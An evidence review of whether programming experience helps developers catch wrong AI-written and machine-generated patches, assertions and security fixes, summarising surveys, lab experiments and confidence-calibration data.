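Experienced developers have seen more programs fail, so they know of likely faults that a diff doesn't show. Someone who has repaired a broken path check will think of neighbouring directories when reviewing another. This knowledge should matter most when a patch leaves out a necessary line. They also learn from experience how to follow up a suspicion, for example by tracing a value through the code by hand or writing a test with an awkward input.

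Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that reviewers can approve an AI-written change in the mistaken belief that they understand it. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change won't work. Reviewers don't have to understand an AI-written change that has already passed its tests. Spinellis infers that juniors are more at risk, citing the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task tend to overrate themselves because judging the work takes the same skill as doing it. This is a reasonable guess from general psychology, but Spinellis offers no data on code.

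Developers' descriptions of their own habits fit this view. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 users of AI assistants in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers. About 11% of the 72 with up to seven years' programming experience said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it, compared with about 51% of the 41 with eight years or more. People who read more carefully also reported accepting buggy AI code less often (correlation −0.53). In *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), a survey of 162 people, about 45% of professionals said they always checked AI code, and only people with no programming background said they never did. A senior engineer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) described juniors who give the AI a problem, accept whatever passes the tests and move on.

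None of this shows that experienced developers detect more errors. Experienced people know how a careful engineer is supposed to answer, and seniors' complaints about juniors don't measure how many errors either group catches. Careful reading doesn't guarantee detection, since all but one of Latif's 116 respondents had at some point accepted AI code with a subtle bug. Latif's team also watched 14 developers at work and asked them to explain or change part of what they had built. How well they understood the code depended on whether they had written it themselves or it followed their team's conventions, and seniority made no clear difference.

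Skill also doesn't easily explain the jump at eight years. In Bergersen's tests of professional developers, experience stopped predicting skill after about four years. Developers with eight years of experience learned to program before AI assistants existed and may have kept the habit of reading code. They may also be the ones blamed when a bad change is released.

### Why it might not

Experts read code quickly because they recognise familiar patterns instead of working through every step. This saves a lot of time as long as code that looks right usually is right. Spinellis argues that language models make appearance a less reliable guide. A more experienced reviewer can often catch a person's slip by thinking about the problem differently, but a model produces plausible code even when the code is wrong. This slightly overstates the difference, since the kernel maintainers' first fix for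 Copy Fail was also plausible and wrong. Still, reviewers who rely on clumsy code as a warning sign will see it less often in a model's output.

Success with a tool can also make people check less. A developer who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 suggestions has some reason to skim the next one. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) cite automation research in which people grew more biased towards trusting a tool as it performed better. One engineer they interviewed, with four years' experience, admitted becoming lazy with AI tools and no longer reading line by line.

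Seniority doesn't seem to stop reviewers from being influenced by irrelevant information about a code change. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers rated identical code lower for quality, readability and security when they thought a junior developer had written it. Senior and junior reviewers did not differ significantly in this bias. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received review comments from a language model. The comments drew their attention to more low-severity problems, but they found no more high-severity ones and saved no time.

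Both arguments can be true of the same person. Suppose an experienced developer is better than a novice at telling correct patches from wrong ones, but is also more inclined to accept the tool's patches. As before, *d′* in the invented figures below is sensitivity, and a negative *c* means a tendency to accept.

| | Novice | Experienced developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
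| Response bias (*c*) | 0 | −0.2 |
| Correct patches accepted | 62% | 76% |
| Wrong patches accepted | 38% | 38% |

Experienced developers are better at judging patches overall, but they accept just as many wrong patches as less experienced developers do. A study that used only wrong patches would therefore show no effect of experience.

### Thirty-five professionals and 189 patches

Le and colleagues wanted to check how fairly researchers grade the output of program-repair tools, including their own tools. Thirty-five professional developers, 33 of them from two large software companies, judged 189 patches that research teams had already labelled. The patches came from eight tools and 13 real projects. The developers worked in seven groups, each with a similar mix of juniors and seniors, and everyone in a group judged the same patches. Each developer agreed to spend up to an hour. If the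 patches were split evenly among the groups, each developer had 27 to judge and at most a little over two minutes for each.

The task was much easier than ordinary review, because the developers saw the project's real fix next to each machine-generated patch. They were asked whether the two were equivalent in meaning and could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They could also open the source files and read the output of the failing tests.

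For 187 of the patches, one answer had a majority among the five developers:

| | Majority said wrong | Majority said correct |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 95 | 23 |
| Some didn't know, the rest agreed | 37 | 0 |
| At least one gave the opposite answer | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 152 | 35 |

Pairs of developers had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.69, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

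Le and colleagues don't give an error rate for individual developers, but their table lets us estimate a range. At most two of the five developers can disagree with the majority on any patch. So of the 760 judgements on patches that the majority considered wrong, between 20 and 40 (3% to 5%) were mistaken acceptances. For patches that the majority considered correct, between 7% and 14% of judgements were mistaken rejections. These figures assume that the majority was always right. They are still far lower than the error rates in the experiments below, most likely because the developers were given the answer.

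Some of the mistakes were lapses of attention. The researchers wrote to 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without mentioning the disagreement. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to match the majority.

The research teams' labels matched the developers' majority on 166 of the 187 patches (89%). Among the clear disagreements, the developers rejected 10 of the 43 patches the researchers had called correct, and accepted only two that the researchers had rejected. In this case, the researchers, who specialize in program repair, were more lenient than working programmers. Self-interest may have contributed, though the researchers had graded competitors' patches as well as their own.

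Two automatic test generators did much worse than the people. Together they exposed 51 of the 152 wrong patches, about a third. But those 51 included one that a research team had mislabelled as correct.

Le and colleagues report no comparison between their 20 juniors and 15 seniors. They used seniority only to balance the groups, so the study provides no evidence on whether experience helps. Juniors and seniors judged the same patches, so the individual answers would allow a direct comparison. That comparison would probably show little, because the developers made so few mistakes that seniors had almost no room to do better.

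### When the suggested patch is wrong

Developers also come across machine-written patches while trying to fix a bug themselves. In experiments on this situation, participants can test, change or discard the patch, and the researchers grade the repair they submit instead of asking for a verdict on the patch.

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues gave five real bugs to 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 workers from an online task platform, most of them developers. For each bug, participants received either the name of the faulty method or one of two generated patches that passed the tests. Earlier raters had judged one patch more acceptable than the other. Participants given the lower-rated patch repaired bugs correctly less often (33%) than those given only the location (48%), while those given the higher-rated patch did so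 71% of the time.

The engineers worked faster than the students, but the difference is hard to interpret. The students sat in a supervised room for up to two hours and produced 216 usable repairs of a possible 220. The engineers worked online, could skip any bug, and produced 68 of a possible 140. If they skipped the bugs they found hard, they would look faster and more accurate than they were.

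Later experiments were just as discouraging. In *Program Repair* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the 20 participants spent longer on a bug when the suggested patch was wrong, but the patch still easily misled them. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019) found that supplying patches did not improve developers' repairs.

*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) provides the best test of experience in this group. Its 40 participants each worked on four of nine real bugs in Java projects, always with the project's tests. In some tasks they also had a suggested fix, which was either the original developers' repair, a correct patch from a tool, or a "deceptive" patch that passed every test but was wrong. Nobody told them where a suggestion came from or whether it was right.

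Eladawy and colleagues found that 93.3% of developers given a correct suggestion repaired the bug, while 67.5% of those given a deceptive one submitted a patch that passed the tests but was still wrong. The odds of a correct repair were 65% lower with a deceptive suggestion than with the tests alone. The researchers found no evidence that programming experience helped developers recognise deceptive suggestions, submit correct patches or work faster.

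Participants rated the deceptive suggestions lower in quality than the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, yet most still submitted wrong code. They may have trusted the passing tests over a vague feeling that something was off. If so, more skill at reading code would not have helped much, but a rule such as "write one new test before accepting" might have, though the experiment didn't try this.

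The abstract describes the participants as developers with a median of six years' experience, but all 40 were graduate or final-year undergraduate students. Their median experience with Java, the language of the bugs, was under two years. The result therefore compares students who had programmed for longer with those who had programmed for less time. One participant reported 41 years of experience, while the oldest participant with a recorded age was 34. The figure could be true, since 13 participants' ages were missing, but such an outlier can distort an analysis based on years of experience.

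Bad suggestions can mislead professional developers too. In a 2024 laboratory study, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks. Some had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest insecure code. These developers ended up with insecure code more often than those who had a code-completion tool or no tool.

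Bappy and colleagues observed 14 professionals as they built or debugged a small program with a current AI assistant. The instructions didn't mention security, and only two people caught a security problem without being prompted to look for one. One saw at once that a profile page took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included one the developer hadn't thought of.

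The researchers grouped participants by whether they started work before, during or after the spread of AI tools, and the two successes came from different groups. They conclude that experience did not reliably predict who did well, but with only two successes, almost no factor could have. All the participants had between one and five years' experience, and they chose their own tasks, so some had much less chance than others to find a flaw. The grouping is also doubtful in places. One of the two successful developers had three years' experience in the winter of 2025–26 but was counted among those who started work before 2022.

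### Judging machine-written assertions

In other studies, participants only read machine output and judge whether it is right. In an early example, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues found incorrect information in 52% of the answers an early version of ChatGPT gave to programming questions. Participants in their small user study overlooked the errors 39% of the time and said they preferred some of ChatGPT's answers because they were thorough and well written.

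The most informative recent experiment is by Kaufman and Murali (2026), *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. In this experiment, language models wrote assertions describing what a function's result should look like. The 86 participants all knew Python, and about two-thirds were professional developers. Each saw ten short functions, each with one assertion, and judged whether the assertion accurately described the function's behaviour. Half the assertions were wrong.

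Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones. Treating the group as a single reviewer gives a *d′* of about 0.6 and a *c* of about −0.3, meaning that they were weak at telling correct assertions from wrong ones and leaned towards accepting them.

One function returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion rebuilds this result from the first list and includes the condition `ret.count(value) == 1`, where `ret` is the function's result. This looks like a check for repeats, but it counts values in the result, while the repeats are in the first list. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion expects two 1s and fails. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Someone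 reading by pattern would miss this kind of error, because the condition looks right but is applied to the wrong list.

Another function produced the opposite result. About 82% of participants caught its wrong assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. These were extreme cases, but they show how much the outcome depends on the item. By contrast, Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. They don't give the size of these effects. They had designed the experiment to test whether written explanations help, which overall they didn't, so their analysis of experience and the other factors was exploratory.

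The researchers then asked ten more people, seven of them professional programmers, to think aloud while judging five assertions each. When participants decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through an input that would break it (18 of 29 cases). But in 14 of those 18 cases they already had doubts and used the input to confirm them. Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and seven of those 12 were mistaken.

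This may explain why experience helped so little. Experienced developers are good at finding inputs that break code, but they have to suspect the code before they start looking. If fluent code doesn't make them suspicious, they won't use that skill. The sample was too small to establish this, and the timings are only loosely consistent with it. In the main experiment, people who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one.

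### Whether the studies really conflict

Experience seems to protect people in the surveys but not in the experiments. But survey respondents described how they check code, while the experiments measured errors, mostly in conditions that gave experts little chance to use what they know.

| | Le | Eladawy | Kaufman and Murali | Bappy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 professionals, up to 10 years' work | 40 students, median 6 years' programming | 86 programmers, mostly 1–10 years' experience | 14 professionals, 1–5 years' experience |
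| Task | Compare a patch with the real fix | Repair a bug, often with a suggestion | Judge an assertion about a short function | Build or debug a program with AI |
| Time | About 2 minutes per patch | Bugs chosen to take under 30 minutes | About 2 minutes per assertion | Part of a session of up to an hour |
| Running code | Read the failing tests' output | Had the project's tests | Not within the questionnaire | Yes |
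| Share of wrong items | About 80% | One of four types of task | 50% | Depended on the AI |
| Wrong items accepted or missed | 3–5% of judgements | 67.5% ended in a wrong patch that passed the tests | 51% of judgements | 12 of 14 people |
| Benefit from experience | Not compared | None found | None found | None found |

Differences between the tasks explain the wide variation in error rates better than differences between the people do. Le's developers could see the correct fix, so they rarely went wrong. Kaufman's participants had only the code and a description, and missed half the errors. Variation this large would make a moderate difference between juniors and seniors hard to detect.

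Short, self-contained functions also suit novices, because the whole problem fits on a screen and knowing how large systems usually fail is of little use. Participants can't set up a proper test in two minutes or run one in a questionnaire. Among Jørgensen's developers, seniority made a clear difference only on the hardest task. An experiment with only easy or very obscure tasks could miss that kind of advantage.

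Incentives probably matter as well. Kaufman's participants received a $12 gift card however well they did, and Bappy's were unpaid. One of Bappy's engineers was satisfied with the assistant's output during the session but said the same result wouldn't be good enough at work. Experienced developers may know better than beginners which situations call for care, and so may take less of it in a study where nothing is at stake.

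The experiments found no evidence that experience helps, but their samples were also too small to rule out a benefit. Years of experience had a correlation of only 0.28 with skill in Jørgensen's data, and they are unlikely to predict detection any better. An experiment with 40 people has a roughly 42% chance of finding a correlation of that size. With 86 people the chance is about 75%, but only if each person's score is precise, and Kaufman's participants judged only about five wrong assertions each. The results do make a large benefit from years alone unlikely, at least on small pieces of code and among people with less than about ten years' experience.

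The claim that experts over-trust AI has even less direct support. None of these experiments found that experienced people accepted more wrong code than beginners. The strongest version of the claim is that experts over-trust a tool after months of good results, and a one-hour session in which half the items are wrong can't reproduce that. If anything, so many errors would make people more cautious. To test the claim, researchers would need to have developers work for weeks with a tool that is nearly always right, then insert a few known faults towards the end.

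## Experiments on security fixes: students, developers and specialists

Like any bug fix, a security patch has to make the program do what it should, but it also has to close every route by which an attacker could reach the flaw. If an ordinary fix misses a rare case, a few users run into trouble and can usually work around it, but an attacker can look for a case that a security patch misses and trigger it at will.

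A reviewer can mistakenly accept a security patch that leaves the vulnerability in place, or one that removes it but breaks something else. *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024) gives examples of both from SeqTrans, a repair tool built for security bugs. Of ten SeqTrans patches that passed the tests, four were correct, three left the vulnerability in place, and three removed it but broke something else.

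Security specialists ought to be better at spotting subtly wrong fixes, because their job is to look for cases that other people forget, but hardly anyone has tested this. The most detailed experiment on wrong machine-written security patches used students, and the one that included specialists showed them only patches that worked.

### Seven vulnerabilities and 34 patches

Papotti and colleagues ran their experiment with master's students in computer science in Amsterdam and kept the answers of 72. Of the students, 58% had never looked for vulnerabilities and 77% had never done any security testing. They had 90 minutes of training on common vulnerabilities, an introduction to repair tools a week later, and then up to three hours in the laboratory.

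The seven vulnerabilities came from real Java projects, and each had an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. They included a path traversal and three infinite loops. For each vulnerability, an editor plug-in marked the faulty line and offered four or five patches from different repair tools. The students knew that all the patches passed the tests. They rated each patch as correct, partially correct or wrong, and then chose one to adopt.

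Three experts had already agreed on a label for every patch. They called a patch partially correct if it removed the vulnerability but might break something else, and wrong if it changed the program's behaviour drastically. The labels don't single out incomplete fixes, which leave another way to exploit the vulnerability, so the experiment can't show how well students spot them.

According to the paper, students on average correctly identified 43% of the wrong patches and 24% of the correct patches, and mistook 11% of the wrong patches for correct ones. The 43% doesn't match the paper's counts, which give 67%. The table pools those counts.

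| Experts' label | Patches | Students said wrong | Students said partially correct | Students said correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 17 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Partially correct | 10 | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct | 7 | 56% | 22% | 22% |

The other two figures differ slightly from the table because the paper averages them across vulnerabilities. The counts also cover 73 people, although the paper reports keeping 72.

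Papotti and colleagues conclude that wrong patches are easier to identify than correct ones, and that code review is an effective way to filter out bad patches. The students did identify wrong patches more reliably, but this is weak evidence of their skill because they leaned heavily towards rejecting. They called more than half of the correct patches wrong, so a project that relied on their reviews would have discarded most of the good patches too.

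Students judged a patch correct 289 times, but they were right in only 113 of those cases (39%). Most of the patches they reviewed were bad, so even a strict reviewer who has trouble telling good patches from bad will approve many bad ones.

Some students rejected correct patches because they looked crude. For one of the infinite loops, several patches only removed code. One student objected that deleting parts of the program was a bad idea, while another saw that the deleted code served no purpose.

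### Weak sensitivity and a strict threshold

The formulas for sensitivity and response bias make the pattern easier to compare with other experiments. Taking the paper's averages, students accepted 24% of correct patches (H) and 11% of wrong ones (F), if only a verdict of "correct" counts as accepting:

d′ = z(0.24) − z(0.11) = −0.71 + 1.23 ≈ 0.5

c = −(−0.71 − 1.23) / 2 ≈ 1.0

The d′ of 0.5 for Papotti's students is low, and about the same as the 0.6 for the programmers who judged Kaufman and Murali's assertions. But those programmers leaned towards accepting, and accepted half of the wrong assertions. The students accepted only about a tenth of the wrong patches, mostly because they leaned strongly towards rejecting, which was sensible when only seven of the 34 patches were correct.

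This estimate of d′ is rough. The formulas assume a choice between two answers, but the students had three. If "partially correct" also counts as accepting, H rises to 44% and F to 33%, and d′ falls to about 0.3. Pooling people with different thresholds also tends to understate their sensitivity. There were also only seven correct patches. Only 5% of students recognised one of these as correct, while 40% recognised another, so a different selection could have changed the result considerably.

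The students had to choose a patch to adopt, which gives a second measure that a general tendency to reject patches can't affect. For the four vulnerabilities (of seven) that had a correct patch on offer, students picked a correct one 149 times out of 292 (51%), a little better than the roughly 36% expected from picking at random. They also tended to adopt patches that appeared earlier in the list.

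These errors were probably easier to see than most subtly wrong fixes, since the experts thought the wrong patches were clearly wrong. Sensitivity could well be even lower for an incomplete fix, in which all the visible lines are correct.

### A "security tool" label, true or false

Before the reviewing began, the researchers split the students into two groups in separate rooms. After the students had made their choices, the researchers truthfully told one group that SeqTrans was a security tool. They falsely told the other group that a general-purpose tool was a security tool. All the students could then change their choices.

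Students in both groups tended to switch to the patches with the security label. In the group told the truth, 36 of the switches replaced one wrong patch with another, and 17 replaced a correct patch with a wrong one. The label was accurate but a poor guide to correctness, because SeqTrans had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities.

Papotti and colleagues attribute this to authority bias, the tendency to defer to someone who seems to be an expert. That is the most likely explanation, because the students had just examined the patches and the label added no information about the code. Having another group reconsider its choices without any label would have helped, since some people change their minds whenever they get the chance, though that alone wouldn't move them towards one particular tool.

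It is less clear whether a false label works as well as a true one. In a 2022 registered report with the same title, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci had predicted that the two groups would switch equally often. The group with the false label switched somewhat more often, and the statistical test did not establish that the rates were equivalent.

Even before students knew what SeqTrans was, they adopted its patches in 185 of 511 choices (36%), compared with about 21% for random picking, although six of its seven patches were wrong. The researchers suggest that the patches followed patterns that looked right for a security fix. If so, both the appearance of the patches and their label drew students to them, and neither had much to do with whether a patch worked.

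Coding agents have since improved on the repair tools used in this experiment, though *PatchBench* (2026) still found key technical limitations in the agents it tested. Better tools leave reviewers fewer wrong patches to catch, but those that remain probably look more like competent work.

### Students and professionals choosing between two good patches

Iannone and colleagues used a similar design with patches from language models, and ran the student sessions between May 2025 and January 2026. They analysed answers from 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Ten of the professionals were software developers. The other four were evaluators at Oppida, a French company that audits software security, and three of them had at least five years' experience. These four evaluators are the closest any of these experiments came to testing specialists.

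Participants saw four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, each with one patch written by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One vulnerability was a case of the faulty path check that accepts a neighbouring directory. Participants rated both patches, chose the one they thought more suitable and explained why. They could not run the code, look at the rest of the project or reject both patches.

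Before the experiment, Iannone and colleagues checked by hand that every patch removed the vulnerability and preserved the program's behaviour. Because there were no wrong patches to catch, the experiment did not measure detection. The researchers say they studied preference among good patches, and their results describe what reviewers value and how a label affects them.

| Reason given for the choice | Students (316 answers) | Professionals (56 answers) |
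|---|---|---|
| Security | 49% | 27% |
| Easier to understand | 34% | 43% |
| Handles errors or preserves behaviour | 32% | 25% |
| Easier to maintain | 19% | 25% |

Professionals also mentioned good coding practices, such as sensible variable names, in 14% of their answers, compared with 3% for students. That difference and the one for security were statistically significant. However, the tests treated the 56 answers as independent when they came from only 14 people, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the answers were independent.

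Professionals talked less about security when choosing a security patch. Iannone and colleagues suggest that they took correctness for granted because they knew both patches had passed the tests. If so, this habit is worrying, since an incomplete fix can also pass the tests.

But good reviewers could have given the same answers. A professional who checks both patches and finds that both fix the vulnerability would reasonably choose the one that is easier to read. A student who is less sure whether either patch works will keep writing about security. The ratings are compatible with this. When asked whether the patches removed the vulnerability, professionals gave averages of 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5 for the two models, and students gave 3.7 and 3.8. Professionals were more confident and they were right, but someone who had merely assumed that the patches worked would also have given high ratings.

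Replacing one good patch with a tidy but incomplete one would show whether the professionals had checked that the patches were correct or had assumed it. Those who had checked would switch to the other patch and say why, while those who had assumed it would keep choosing the tidier code. This matters in practice because, according to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers often judge AI contributions on code quality and on how complete the testing is, and neither guarantees that a patch blocks every route of attack.

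After each choice, Iannone and colleagues falsely told participants that a person had written one of the patches and a language model the other, then let them choose again.

| Label on the patch they had chosen | Students who switched | Professionals who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 10 of 158 (6%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Written by a language model | 30 of 158 (19%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |

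Students abandoned a patch 19% of the time when they thought a model had written it, and 6% of the time otherwise. Some of the switches were probably second thoughts, since participants also switched in 9% of the cases where their explanation didn't mention the authorship label. But the researchers balanced the labels across vulnerabilities and groups, so second thoughts can't easily explain the difference.

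The professionals' rates were identical, but four switches are far too few to show that experience makes people immune to such labels. Even if professionals reacted exactly as the students did, an experiment with 28 choices under each label would detect the effect only about 30% of the time.

False labels led Papotti's students towards a machine described as a security specialist and Iannone's away from one described only as a language model. Students' attitude to machine-written patches seems to depend on what the label implies about competence. The mixed results of the general trust experiments also suggest that this attitude isn't fixed. Switching did no harm in Iannone's experiment because every patch was good, but in Papotti's some students switched away from a correct patch.

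### Finding flaws in code that people wrote

The best evidence on whether experienced people notice security flaws comes from experiments in which they review human-written code. The researchers plant a vulnerability in a change that adds a feature. Reviewers therefore aren't judging a fix, though they still have to notice a flaw without the help of a failing test.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers didn't mention security at first. For 80 of the reviewers, the code was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which text from a user becomes part of a database command and can change what the command does. For the other 66, the code accepted a number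 without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one.

After the first review, the researchers revealed that the code contained a vulnerability and let people look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

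Both flaws arise from unchecked input and have much the same remedy. Reviewers can recognise SQL injection on sight because textbooks cover it widely, but they have to work out for themselves how an attacker could exploit the unchecked number. Incomplete fixes are more like the unchecked number, because the patch already stops the well-known attack.

Years of professional experience did not predict who found the flaw, but how often people had reviewed code in the past year did, as did whether they said they thought about vulnerabilities while writing code. The sample was larger than in most of the experiments on AI code, which makes the lack of an effect for years of experience stronger evidence, though not conclusive. The analysis also included measures such as Java experience and frequency of reviewing, which overlap with years of work and could hide part of their effect.

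Participants in this experiment got the warning along with a second look at the code, so either could have helped them. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) separated these two effects in *Less is More* by randomly assigning 150 people to different instructions before a single review. The new code they reviewed registered users on a website and had two flaws. If a database query failed, the program wrote the user's password and email address to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old hashing method that attackers can break.

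| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log leak | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a checklist made for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A single instruction raised the share of flaws that people found from 12% to 54%, or about 4.5 times. The paper's statement that the instruction made detection eight times as likely is based on a ratio of odds. Checklists added no detectable benefit, even when one of their few items pointed to the flaw.

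Many of these developers could therefore find the flaws but weren't looking for them. Some of those who hadn't been told to look for security problems said they had concentrated on structure and readability, and three said finding such problems wasn't their job. But the instruction couldn't make up for missing knowledge, since most of those who received it and still missed MD5 said they hadn't known enough about it.

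Years of experience again did not predict detection, but experience with a specific problem sometimes helped a great deal. The one person who found the log leak without a prompt worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Such a warning might have helped more than ten years at a company that never had this problem.

Neither experiment counted false reports, which matters because people who look harder for flaws may also report more that don't exist. The earlier of Braz and colleagues' papers cites a 2013 experiment that did consider them, in which Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, as would happen if reviewers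 differed in how readily they reported a suspected flaw.

The instruction to look for security problems probably helped people detect flaws rather than just making them quicker to complain, since they had to point to the actual flaw to score. The number of sound lines they also flagged is unknown. With machine-written patches, such false alarms could be a considerable problem, because each one means either rejecting a good patch or spending time to clear it.

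It's also doubtful how far the benefit carries over to security fixes. Reviewers of these fixes already know that security is the point, as Papotti's students did. A general reminder should help more with an ordinary machine-written change that happens to introduce a vulnerability, like the changes that most of Bappy's professionals overlooked. For security fixes, a more specific instruction might work better, such as "find another way to reach the same flaw", because it would direct attention away from the attack that the patch already stops. Neither experiment tested such an instruction.

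### What specialists have shown so far

While Braz and colleagues were preparing the 2022 task, two security engineers tried it, one with five years of professional security experience and one with two years. Both engineers found both flaws before reading the checklist. Fewer than half of the developers given the same instruction to look for security problems found the log leak. This difference would be expected if security training helps more than years of programming, but the comparison isn't a fair test because it includes only two engineers, who were helping to check the materials.

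Specialists have also scored machine-written fixes, though as part of testing a tool. In *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025), four people with at least two years' experience in software security and in C or C++ compared a model's patches with the known fixes. They scored each patch from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that the patch contained the main idea but was incomplete or had unnecessary logic. The study counted every patch scoring 3 or more as a workable draft.

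That rule is reasonable for a tool that gives developers a starting point, but a reviewer deciding whether to merge should reject a patch that scores 3 because it leaves part of the vulnerability open. Like Le's developers, the raters also judged each patch by how closely it matched the known fix, which makes a missing change much easier to notice.

Trail of Bits found 283 incomplete first fixes in its clients' code, which is better evidence that specialists can catch such errors in practice. However, its engineers had often studied the vulnerability before they saw the fix, a considerable advantage over someone who sees only a diff. The figure also includes only fixes the engineers judged incomplete, so it omits any they wrongly passed.

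There seems to be no published experiment in which security specialists judge a mixture of complete and incomplete AI fixes without seeing the answer. 1Password has published thousands of patches for its six vulnerabilities, including many that repair one route and miss another. Researchers could use these patches, but they would first have to recheck the labels because the automatic graders were often wrong. Giving the same patches to security specialists, ordinary developers and maintainers of the affected projects would show whether security training helps reviewers catch incomplete fixes, or whether they mainly need to know where else in the program to look.

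## Confidence ratings: do reviewers know when they are wrong?

A reviewer who misses a fault but feels unsure can still run the code, write another test or ask a security specialist, while one who feels certain has no reason to. The harm from missed faults therefore depends partly on calibration, the match between how sure reviewers are and how often they are right. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements gets about 70% of them right. People whose confidence exceeds their accuracy are overconfident.

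### Too sure, or sure of the wrong things

Suppose reviewer A accepts or rejects ten patches, reports 90% confidence in every verdict and gets six right. A is overconfident, because A's average confidence is 30 percentage points above A's accuracy. A separate problem is that A's ratings are all the same, so they can't be used to identify the four wrong verdicts. Reviewers B and C in the table are also hypothetical, and each gets six out of ten right.

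| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right verdicts | 90% | 98% | 60% |
| Confidence in the four wrong verdicts | 90% | 78% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 30 points | 30 points | 0 points |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

B is as overconfident as A, but B is less confident when wrong than when right. A team that rechecked every verdict rated below 90% would find all four of B's mistakes and none of A's. C isn't overconfident, but C's ratings are no more useful than A's for choosing what to recheck.

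The Brier score in the last row is a common way to grade confidence with one number:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A reviewer who admits to guessing by always reporting 50% confidence scores 0.25, which is better than A's score. B and C get almost the same score for opposite reasons, so a study should report average overconfidence separately from the difference in confidence between right and wrong verdicts.

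Few studies of code have collected the data to do either. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) lists only four studies that asked people how confident they were in an answer or in their understanding, and only one that asked whether a piece of code was correct.

### Equally sure when right and when wrong

The best recent evidence comes from a study by Kaufman and Murali, in which 86 programmers judged machine-written assertions and rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 5. Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 for each of the four outcomes (accepting a correct assertion, rejecting a correct one, catching a wrong one and missing a wrong one), and the differences were not statistically significant. The programmers caught only 49% of the wrong assertions, and their confidence gave almost no indication of which ones they had missed.

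They were probably also overconfident on average, but this is harder to establish because the scale isn't a percentage. About 61% of their judgements were correct. If 4 out of 5 means 80% sure, they were overconfident by about 19 points. If 0 means a pure guess, which would be right half the time, then 4 means 90% and the gap is 29 points. Some participants may have meant only "fairly sure" by a 4, so the gap could be smaller.

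Kaufman and Murali's participants did seem to sense a problem with the wrong assertions. They rated them slightly lower than correct ones for how completely they described the function (2.35 against 2.66). Eladawy's students also rated deceptive patches lower in quality, but still submitted wrong code. Asking reviewers about quality might therefore reveal doubts that asking about confidence doesn't. However, some of the difference in Kaufman and Murali's data may come from the people who had noticed the mistake.

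In the follow-up interviews, a professional developer judging by intuition said, "I can't think of how I'm not right." Reviewers naturally feel sure when they find no problem, but how much confidence that justifies depends on how well they searched.

### Confidence in code written with an assistant

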